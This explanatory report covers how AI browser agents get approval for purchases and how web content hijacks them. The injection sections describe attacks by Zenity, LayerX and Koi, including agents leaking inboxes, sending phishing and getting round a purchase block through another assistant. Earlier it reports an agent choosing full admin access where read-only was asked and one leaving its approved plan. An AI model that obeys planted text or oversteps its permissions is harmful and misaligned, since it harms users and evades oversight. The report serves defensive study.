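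A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve a specific action before the harness lets the agent take it. The approval covers that action only if the prompt states the details that matter. For a message, these are the recipient and the wording, and for a hotel booking, they are the hotel, room, dates, total and refund deadline.

Users of ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants. The approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown. If a key detail changes, the user must approve the purchase again.

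With plan approval, the user agrees to a course of action before the agent starts. In the older version of Claude's side panel, Claude lists the websites and approach it plans to use. Once the user approves, Claude works within that plan without asking about each step, but still asks before taking sensitive actions. The newer panel, which runs as a Claude Cowork session, skips the plan.

A plan cannot include facts the agent has yet to discover. The user can approve "find a refundable room on the hotel's site and book it", but not a total price that appears only on the last page. An agent may also depart from its plan, so a list of approved sites protects the user only if software outside the model enforces it. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, Borah (2026), who works for a company that sells security for agents, describes a test in which the agent went to a domain outside the approved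 plan, although nobody was attacking it.

Some limits apply whatever the user agrees to. Anthropic blocks financial, adult and cryptocurrency sites, according to Borah, and companies can add their own lists of allowed and blocked sites. Blocking a whole category spares the user a decision, but it also prevents some useful tasks. For example, a block on banking sites protects the guest's bank account but stops the agent from checking the card statement for the hotel's charge.

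### OAuth scopes

When an agent uses an API instead of a web page, the user often grants permission through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another. The limits are called scopes. A hotel might define one scope for reading bookings and another for making or changing them. The process has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the user to a page on the hotel's site that lists the scopes it wants.
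2. The user signs in there and approves or refuses.
3. The hotel gives the software an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each later request.
4. The hotel's server checks the token and refuses any request outside the approved scopes.

The hotel enforces these limits itself, so an agent with read-only access cannot cancel a stay even if it attempts to. An agent working in a signed-in browser session can cancel one.

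Scopes usually describe types of action, though, rather than individual actions. A token for making bookings would normally work for a €5,700 suite as well as a €570 room. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request consent for one transaction with a stated amount and recipient, but the service has to support it.

Agents can also request more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer stopped it.

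### Current defaults

The main products differ most in how much they let the agent do before the payment page.

| Product | When the user has to approve, by default | Who completes a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, newer panel | Sensitive information, authorisations and permanent deletions; other actions only when a safety check raises a concern | The user |
| ChatGPT | Each new site, in the Chrome extension; bookings and payments, in the cloud browser | The agent, after approval |
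| Google's auto browse | Signing in, and usually submitting a form | The user |

Claude in Chrome has three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. In "Automatically approve", the default in the newer panel, an automated check reviews every action. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about each step. In "Skip all approvals", Claude takes ordinary actions without any review. Purchases are off limits in all three modes.

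In August 2025, the first version of Claude for Chrome asked the user before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data (Willison, 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*). Anthropic has since tightened the rule on purchases and loosened the one on routine clicks. It still prohibited permanent deletion in August 2026, but by November it allowed this with the user's explicit permission. The company advises users to watch closely or consider manual approval when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

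### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent finds a refundable room for €540 including tax, and the last page adds a resort fee of €25 a night, bringing the total to €615. The agent still has permission to use the site and make bookings, but this booking no longer fits the user's goal, so the agent should stop. If the user approved the booking at €540, that approval does not cover the new total.

A spending limit on the card would block this booking only if the hotel charged the fee at booking. Many hotels collect such fees at the desk, so the card payment would be €540, within a €600 limit, even though the stay costs €615. The agent has to compare the limit with the full cost of the stay.

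In the second case, the booking form has one box for the hotel's terms and another for its newsletter. The guest can't book without accepting the terms, so a request to book arguably includes consent to ordinary terms, but less clearly to unusual ones, such as a charge for leaving early. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives agent providers two options. They can treat a purchase as authorised if it meets the most important conditions, such as those on refunds, or they can have the user review the terms before every purchase. The second option reduces the legal risk but makes the product less attractive.

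The booking does not require the newsletter, so the agent should leave that box empty, or clear it if the hotel has already ticked it. Auto browse may hand control to the user to accept the terms. Claude needs explicit permission to grant "authorizations", but Anthropic's guide does not say whether accepting a hotel's terms by ticking a box counts as one.

In the third case, the same room costs €570 with free cancellation and €480 without. The cheaper rate is within the budget and on an approved site, so a site grant and a spending limit would both allow it. Only the user's goal rules it out. The agent can mention the €90 saving but should not choose the cheaper rate for the user. The prompt "Book three nights for €480?" would be worse than no prompt if it led the user to approve the wrong rate because it looked like a bargain.

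### The argument for confirmation prompts

Each of these cases seems to have the same solution, which is to ask the user before the final click. The argument for this depends on three premises:

1. The prompt shows the user the true state of the page, including what the action will do.
2. The user understands it.
3. The user makes a decision and does not approve by habit.

If all three hold, the agent does only what the user has knowingly accepted. Otherwise, the harness still records an approval, but the user's click is weak evidence of what they wanted.

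#### Does the prompt show what will happen?

Many approval prompts give users too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found products that ask "Allow this action?" without context. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, appear with less common kinds of approval.

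*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not have made an informed choice. The equivalent on a hotel's site would be a request for permission to "click Confirm" that omits the total and the refund terms.

A permission prompt can also describe one action accurately but leave out its context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers steps that are acceptable individually but together produce something the user ruled out. It proposes a prompt that links the requested action to earlier ones and to their combined result. For example, each field in a hotel booking form might look harmless even though the agent is making a second reservation for the same nights.

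#### Does the user understand it?

Giving users more information about an agent's work does not guarantee that they make better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

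In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output but did not run the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Someone booking a hotel could make the same mistake by carefully checking the dates and price but not the cancellation terms.

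A short booking prompt with the total, the limit and the refund deadline should be easier to judge than a coding agent's work. Security risks are harder to judge because the user may have no way of seeing them. Willison objected to the first Claude extension, arguing that ordinary users cannot reasonably be expected to judge these risks well.

#### Does the user approve by habit?

The evidence against the third premise is the strongest, though most of it comes from coding. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. To test users' judgment, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these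 commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. People may take more care with their own money. Still, smaller studies had similar results. Of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. In 80 of the file incidents, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

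What Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue" makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver, so software that learns from it could give an agent permissions its user never meant to grant.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because users may reject a plan to improve it. But they suggest that people pay more attention to questions that are rare and about the work itself. A prompt before a hotel booking is both, so the 13.6% figure probably underestimates how often a guest would catch a wrong total.

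### Fewer prompts, better prompts or another reviewer

One response is for agents to ask for permission less often. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that agents in 2025 usually worked from start to finish and showed the user only the result. That suits a research summary but not a non-refundable booking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, includes cases in which agents took consequential actions without pausing for approval and others in which they acted faster than anyone could react. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers also prefer to complete the last step themselves.

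Asking users for permission less often would not be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

A second approach is to match the prompt to the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo an action and giving stronger warnings or asking again when they can't. For the hotel, the agent could change the search dates without asking, mention the free cancellation when it asks about the €570 room, and require a more deliberate approval for the €480 one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes risk-based screening as the only method claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, but found no commercial product using it.

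Anthropic's auto mode comes close to such screening. A second model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only six that the testers had caught.

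Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A model also graded the harm.

Users seem reluctant to rely on such a reviewer for important tasks. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants would use automatic approval only when little was at stake, and one would not use it at all. Participants preferred the paper's system, Conleash, which applies boundaries the user has set and asks about actions outside them. When the researchers described a case where the two systems disagreed and Conleash would have asked the user, all 16 preferred Conleash's decision.

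Their preference is reasonable for purchases. A second model can recognise a dangerous command, such as one that deletes a database, but whether to book a room depends on what the user wants. The model cannot determine whether a hotel credit counts as a refund unless the user has specified this. For the hotel, it would be sensible for a program to compare the total with €600, a second model to check the refund terms against the request, and the user to answer one prompt with the final details.

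### What a mandate proves

A prompt leaves a record with the agent's provider, but the hotel and the bank may never see it. A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. Google announced a system for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes two parts, an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, whose signatures tie the purchase to the user's stated limits. More recent descriptions, including Chargeflow's, refer to a checkout mandate for the details of the purchase and a payment mandate for the amount.

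A hotel booking with mandates would work roughly like this:

1. The user gives the limits: one refundable room, three nights from 12 March, at most €600.
2. The agent finds a room, and the hotel signs the checkout it offers, including the terms and the total.
3. The checkout mandate records those details and the user's consent.
4. The payment mandate authorises a specific amount, here €570.
5. If somebody later disputes the charge, the parties compare the mandates and receipts.

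A valid signature shows that someone with the user's signing key approved certain details and that nobody has altered them since. The hotel could not later claim that the user had agreed to €615, and the user could not easily deny having approved €570.

But as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, the signatures do not show that the purchase matched the request. The user asks in ordinary language, and software must convert the request into fields for someone to sign. If it records the dates and the €600 limit but leaves out "refundable", the €480 room still satisfies the mandate. A signature also does not show that the user read the details, since someone who approves by habit produces the same mandate as someone who checks every line. Mandates are also available only where the merchant has adopted them.

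Other payment systems have similar limits. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent pays with a token that works for only one merchant and one cart total. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol rejects spending beyond the user's limits before the payment goes through, according to FBT Gibbons. These limits could stop an overcharge, but they don't check whether the agent chose the right room.

In September 2026, six banks called for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do before the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* notes that the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard have no category for evidence of how an agent interpreted its instructions.

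### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

US law is clearer about disputes between a customer and a bank than about disputes between a customer and an agent's provider, and it treats debit and credit cards differently. According to Goodwin, Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, presumes that a customer who hands over payment credentials has authorised the payments that follow, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. The customer may therefore have no right to a refund from the bank if an agent makes a wrong purchase.

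For credit cards, Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This probably covers payments made by an AI agent too. But customers can dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Goodwin considers the division of risk between customers and banks clear enough, while Chargeflow cautions that regulators have not yet applied these definitions to AI agents.

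Card networks have added their own rules. Visa's rules, in the edition of 24 October 2026, make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by TinyFish. The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent, put an expiry date on the instructions, buy only within the cardholder's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The rules do not include a separate dispute procedure, so they do not specify what happens when a provider breaks those criteria and the cardholder objects.

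FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, although the company has programmes for agent payments. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover eligible cardholders when a registered agent makes a mistaken purchase, but it did not say how it would treat the merchant.

Some banks are changing their terms. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, in force since 24 November 2026, the bank may treat a request made through a third-party AI tool as if it came directly from the customer. Customers may have even less protection when an agent pays in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), because those payments carry no standard right to reverse a charge.

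If a US cardholder's agent books a €480 non-refundable room by mistake, the payment probably counts as authorised because the cardholder gave the agent access to the card. A claim that the hotel failed to deliver would also be weak, because the hotel is ready to provide the room it advertised. The guest would have a stronger case if the hotel had added an undisclosed resort fee, because the charge would then differ from the agreed price.

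The guest whose agent booked the wrong room may have a better claim against the agent's provider. No card-network rule makes the provider pay, according to Chargeflow, so the claim would rest on the provider's contract or on general legal principles. Goodwin expects such cases to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Its example is a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition, even if unstated. The hotel guest did say "refundable", so the provider would find that claim harder to dispute.

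At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). No law written specifically for agents' purchases is yet in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would let consumers set how freely an agent may buy for them, with fines of up to 6% of a company's turnover.

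## How web content hijacks agents

A mandate or a confirmation prompt records what the user wants from an agent, but neither stops other people from giving the agent instructions. To book a room, the agent has to read the hotel's site, including text by advertisers and earlier guests. Any of them can write an instruction for the agent, and if the agent follows it as though the user had typed it, the result is a prompt injection. Security researchers call this kind "indirect" because the attacker puts the instruction in a page, email or file instead of sending it to the agent.

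### One stream of text

A conventional program can keep commands apart from data. When a hotel's booking system saves a guest's name, it can send the database the command and the name separately. The database then stores the name as text, even if it looks like a command.

At each step, an agent's harness joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the page's text into one sequence, and the language model uses all of it to decide what to do next. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes the agent's vulnerability to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data in this sequence. The harness can label each part, and developers can train models to give the user's words priority. But the model has to interpret the labels too, and nothing in the sequence forces it to respect them.

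An agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page. Booking forms contain legitimate ones, such as "choose a check-in date" or "accept the terms to continue", which the agent has to follow to book the room. It must judge each time whether an instruction serves the user's goal. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also warns against treating it as a problem that developers can solve once.

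### Phishing, software flaws and ordinary mistakes

In phishing, an attacker imitates a trusted company to obtain a password or a payment. The security company Guardio tested AI browsers on a fake Walmart store and on a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo, and the agents were fooled. An agent that buys from a fake shop is still trying to do what its user asked, whereas prompt injection makes an agent do something its user never asked for, and can happen on a genuine site.

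A software flaw is an error in the code around the model, which a programmer can find and correct. A model's own mistake, such as misreading a tax line, can happen without an attacker, but the result can look the same as a hijacking. A guest who ends up with a non-refundable room cannot tell from the confirmation whether the agent misread the rate or obeyed an instruction planted on the page. The record of the run may show which happened if the harness saved the page's text.

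### When an injection does serious harm

Suppose an earlier guest, in a review on the hotel's site, asked AI assistants to recommend a friend's café. The hotel's owner has not noticed the request.

1. The user asks the agent for a refundable room, and the agent opens the reviews to compare rooms.
2. The harness sends the model the whole review, along with the user's request.
3. The model treats the request about the café as part of its task.
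4. The agent books the right room and ends its report by recommending the café.

This injection worked but did almost no harm, because the planted instruction was only to add a few words. To steal the user's data, an attacker needs an agent that can access private information, reads text from someone the user has no reason to trust, and can send information out. An agent that can fill in web forms can send information out even without an email account.

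For an agent to take an unwanted action, it only has to read untrusted text and be able to act. It could, for example, cancel an existing stay without revealing any information. The set-ups in the hotel example therefore carry very different risks, even if the agent reads the same review in all of them.

| The agent's set-up | Private information within reach | What it can do | Plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
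| Reads and summarises, logged out | Only what the user typed | Write an answer | A misleading recommendation |
| Fills in forms, logged out | The guest's contact details | Submit forms | Details sent to the wrong party |
| Signed in to the hotel's site only | Past stays and loyalty points | Book, cancel and change settings | A cancelled stay or lost points |
| Works in the user's usual profile | Email and every other signed-in account | Act in all of them | Stolen messages and accounts |

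Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, says, "A browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk." Some risk remains because a user may act on a false summary.

### Why separate origins do not help

The browser's same-origin policy limits how a website's code can access other sites, but it does not limit the agent, which can open the same tabs as the user. A sentence planted on a hotel's page could therefore lead the agent to read an email in one tab and type its contents into a form in another. The browser treats each step as an action the user is entitled to take.

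The effect resembles cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which one website makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Developers built defences against it over many years, but those defences rely on the user choosing what to click. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft and confusion between sessions in several products. It does not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

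Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that their rules about what the agents could read varied widely. On ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's now-retired browser, the team got one website to steal information from another site embedded in it, according to the University of Washington, as if an advertisement beside an inbox could read the emails. The team found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Kohlbrenner concluded in April 2026 that browser agents weren't ready for the public.

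### LayerX's game

In June 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published a test of five AI browsers and the Claude extension for Chrome. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, then asked each agent to play it and win. By the last step, the agents had learned that the usual rules did not apply. That step involved copying login details from a code repository, and all six agents copied them and gave them to the page. The login details were fake and came from a text file that LayerX had prepared for the test.

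A real attacker would first have to get someone to visit the page and ask an agent to play, so this case is less alarming than one in which an agent finds a planted sentence during ordinary work. However, it shows that an agent's training to protect passwords can fail once a page has changed how the agent understands its situation.

LayerX reported the problem to the six companies between October 2025 and January 2026, and lists their responses:

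| Company | Product | Response listed by LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | Patch failed |
| Perplexity | Comet | Closed or ignored the report |
| Fellou | Fellou | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | No response |

OpenAI's fix probably blocks this game or others like it, but it cannot have removed the underlying weakness, because Zenity, another security company, hijacked Atlas using a different method.

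### The zero-click cases of August 2026

Zenity (2026) presented its attacks at the Black Hat security conference under the name PleaseFix. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists five affected products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. "Zero-click" means the victim never clicks on anything malicious, although in the examples below the victim does ask an agent to do an ordinary task.

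In one demonstration, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post redirected the agent, which opened the user's WhatsApp account in the browser and sent phishing messages to every contact. In another, Atlas put goods in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, but the agent got around this by asking Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order (SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*).

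The Claude demonstration began with a request to summarise recent emails, one of which contained invisible text. The agent then helped the attacker copy the inbox and share the user's files in Google Drive. The researchers also took over accounts on Slack and X by requesting a sign-in or password reset and having the agent pass on the verification codes that arrived by email.

Zenity reported these cases to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and to OpenAI in January. Anthropic classed the reports as "informative" and OpenAI acknowledged them, but SecurityWeek reported in August that the problems remained unpatched. Of the companies behind the five products, some issued fixes and others argued that their agents were working as intended.

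Restricting what an agent can access limits the damage from planted instructions, even though the agent might still obey them. "This is not a bug we can patch away," said Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, as quoted by CTech, and he is right about the underlying cause. But Perplexity was able to prevent some of the consequences in its Comet browser, where a poisoned calendar invitation had led the agent to read files on the user's computer and open an unlocked 1Password vault. Perplexity blocked the agent from accessing local files, according to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*. By 13 February 2026, Zenity had confirmed that the attacks no longer worked.

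LayerX and Zenity sell protection against such attacks, and Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the same week, so both have reason to choose dramatic examples. But the University of Washington team has no such product and found the same structural problem, so there is little doubt that the weakness is real.

### A flaw that could be patched

In March 2026, Koi Security disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension that had similar effects but a different cause. The flaw let any website send Claude a prompt "as if the user wrote" it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The user only had to visit the page.

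The attack combined two programming errors. The extension accepted prompts from any web address ending in claude.ai, on the assumption that Anthropic controlled them all. One of those addresses hosted another company's CAPTCHA, which had an error that let outsiders run their own code there. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that neither flaw mattered alone, but in Koi's demonstration the two together let an attacker steal access to the user's Gmail account.

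In this case, the extension misidentified the attacker's message as coming from Claude's user, so even a model that followed only its user's instructions would have followed it. Programmers could fix this error, and Koi advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later. In Zenity's email case, the harness correctly delivered the text as part of an email and the model followed it anyway, so stricter checks on the sender's address would not have helped.

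### Injections on real websites

Demonstrations of what an attacker could do don't show how often attacks happen. To measure this, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive made in October 2025 for thousands of phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, spread over 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, or about one host in 87,000. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording.

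Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Many operators wanted to keep AI companies from copying their content, to detect bots or to improve their own reputation. The most common template was only a request for random numbers. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information sent with a page, which an agent working from screenshots would not normally receive.

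Comments and other user contributions, like the café review in the hotel example, accounted for only 220 injections, or 1.8%. But such archives leave out private email and most social media, the channels Zenity's attacks came through.

Most planted text also has little effect. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials, and far less often when they received the page's structure as well as its text. But summarising is a simpler task than booking, and the injections were found on the web rather than refined against a particular agent.

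Google searched the same public archive and published similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents and some helpful notes for AI summaries. Only a few injections aimed to steal data, and those were crude. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more useful targets.

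Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its web traffic data for injections and described 12 cases in March 2026. Some were attempts at fraud or theft. One page had instructions for agents to buy running shoes, and two others had instructions to send $5,000 to an attacker's account. The website of a spa in Costa Rica contained hidden text instructing AI models to write only positive reviews.

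In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of the injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised transactions. The figures don't count how many succeeded. Unit 42 rates a hidden line telling an agent to delete its database as "critical", even if no agent able to do so ever reads it. The group also reported the first injection it had seen that was meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. The page contained 24 separate attempts, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

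Criminals have begun to use the method in organised campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two that the security company Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to collect payments, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them.

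There is strong evidence that researchers can hijack agents and that people plant injections on real sites, including for fraud, but the evidence of harm to actual users is weak. The surveys by Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Unit 42 count planted text, and none of them establishes that a user lost money or data. Losses could still have gone unrecognized, because a website's owner usually cannot see what an agent did afterwards on other sites, and a victim may blame the loss on the agent's own error.

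### Manipulation without hidden commands

A website can also steer an agent with the tricks it uses on people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) defines dark patterns as interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into doing something that benefits the site's owner or an advertiser. Examples include pre-ticked boxes, false countdowns and advertisements that look like ordinary buttons. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found dark patterns on 11% of shopping sites.

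Suppose the hotel's form adds travel insurance for €24 unless the guest unticks a box, raising the price of the booking from €570 to €594. The room is refundable, the dates are right and the total is under €600, so the booking would pass a check against the user's limits, even though it includes insurance the guest did not ask for. A search for planted instructions would also find nothing, because the page contains no text addressed to the agent.

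*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task contained a trick that the agent could avoid while still completing the task. On the artificial sites, the tricks worked on agents in 60% to 79% of runs and on people in 31%. The agents completed nearly every task when the tricks were removed, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

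*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, detected no overall difference between agents and people in how well they avoided tricks. The researchers inserted the tricks into 55 live shopping and service websites and tested five agents and 29 people, who believed the study was about online shopping. People avoided 67.5% of the tricks. The best agent avoided 68.3% and the worst 62.4%.

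The table shows the share of tricks that worked. It includes later results from *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) for an agent without special protection on two other sets of tests. One, TrickyArena, covers shopping, news, streaming and health sites. The other, WebDecept, changes the pages of a simulated shop while the agent is using it (*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, 2026).

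| Test | Worked on agents | Worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON, artificial sites | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON, copies of real sites | 55–71% | 33% |
| SusBench, live sites with added tricks | 32–38% | 33% |
| TrickyArena, one trick at a time | 29.5% | – |
| TrickyArena, several tricks together | 54.4% | – |
| WebDecept, simulated shop | 37.5% | – |

People did about equally well in DECEPTICON and SusBench, but agents did much worse in DECEPTICON. The choice of model does not explain this gap, since GPT-5 fell for 71% of the tricks on DECEPTICON's artificial sites and 32% in SusBench, although the two studies ran it in different harnesses.

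The tricks themselves are a more likely explanation. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each artificial task and used the result to make the trick harder to avoid, so these tricks may work especially well on agents. They also included obstruction, such as pop-ups that make comparing prices difficult, which steered agents in at least 86% of runs. SusBench has no such category. Results differed even for tricks with the same name. Claims about a product's popularity worked on agents in 60% to 94% of runs in DECEPTICON, but agents in SusBench fell for fewer than 8% of them.

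The two studies therefore do not settle whether agents are easier to manipulate than people. Cuvin and colleagues also report that tricks work better on larger models and models that reason longer, but in their main comparison GPT-5 resisted them slightly better than the older GPT-4o. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

In SusBench, agents and people both avoided most of the obvious tricks, such as guilt-inducing messages and fake reviews. Both did badly when the site hid important information, selected an option in advance or used confusing wording. People avoided 44% of the preselected options, and agents avoided between 13% and 37%. When information was hidden, people avoided the trick 18% of the time and agents 8% to 15%.

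An agent's vulnerability also depends on what the harness shows the model. Agents that received a list of page elements avoided at least 93% of pop-up advertisements, because the list included close buttons that were hard to see. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66%. The screenshot agents avoided 84% of disguised advertisements, while two of the three agents with element lists avoided fewer than half. The lists included the fake button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

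A user who watches the agent work may not catch these tricks either. Of the 29 people in SusBench, 25 thought the added tricks were a normal part of the websites, and several said they dismissed such things by reflex. The participants were young, well educated and shopped online every week. For the hotel booking, a final prompt that listed every item in the total, instead of only "€594, refundable", would at least show the guest the €24 for insurance.

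## Defences against hijacking and how well they work

Suppose a review on the hotel's website contains hidden instructions for AI agents to open the guest's email and paste the latest messages into a feedback form on another site. A developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, scan pages for them, check each action before the agent takes it, or keep the agent out of the email account. Training, scanning and checking make the attack less likely to work, while restricting access limits the damage if it does.

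Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted injections or attacked scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Anthropic's published rates for browser agents range from 0% to 31.5%, and one of its models reached 90.93% in a test of coding agents.

### What each defence relies on

Developers can train the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Anthropic puts such instructions into simulated pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, including ones that look urgent or official. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and also uses spotlighting, which tells the model to favour the user's and developer's instructions over anything on the page. Training protects the agent on every site it visits, but it only makes the model less likely to obey a malicious instruction, so an attacker can keep rewording the instruction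 until it works.

A classifier is a separate program, often a small model, that scans content and flags anything suspicious. Anthropic's classifiers look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements. Perplexity has released BrowseSafe, a classifier for web pages, along with a set of test pages.

Classifiers also raise false alarms, which matter because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one host in 87,000. If a classifier caught every injection but wrongly flagged one clean site in 1,000, about 87 of the 88 alarms it raised across 87,000 sites would be false. An agent that stopped at every alarm would probably lose more bookings to false alarms than to attacks. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

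An action check examines what the agent is about to do, regardless of what it has read. Anthropic's auto mode combines such a check with a scan of incoming content, so an attack has to get past both. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, 1% would get through. But subtle attacks may be more likely to pass both layers, which would raise that share.

Fixed limits are rules in ordinary code. If the guest's email is not on the list of sites allowed for the task, the agent cannot open it, and this doesn't depend on a model detecting malicious text. The rules need to cover more than which sites the agent can open. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found browser designs that let an agent read text masked on screen, such as a password the user has typed.

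### Google's design for Chrome

Parker describes how Google combines these defences in Chrome. The main model, called the planner, reads pages and chooses the next step. Google treats it as vulnerable because it reads untrusted text, and surrounds it with other checks. In the full design, a hotel booking would work like this:

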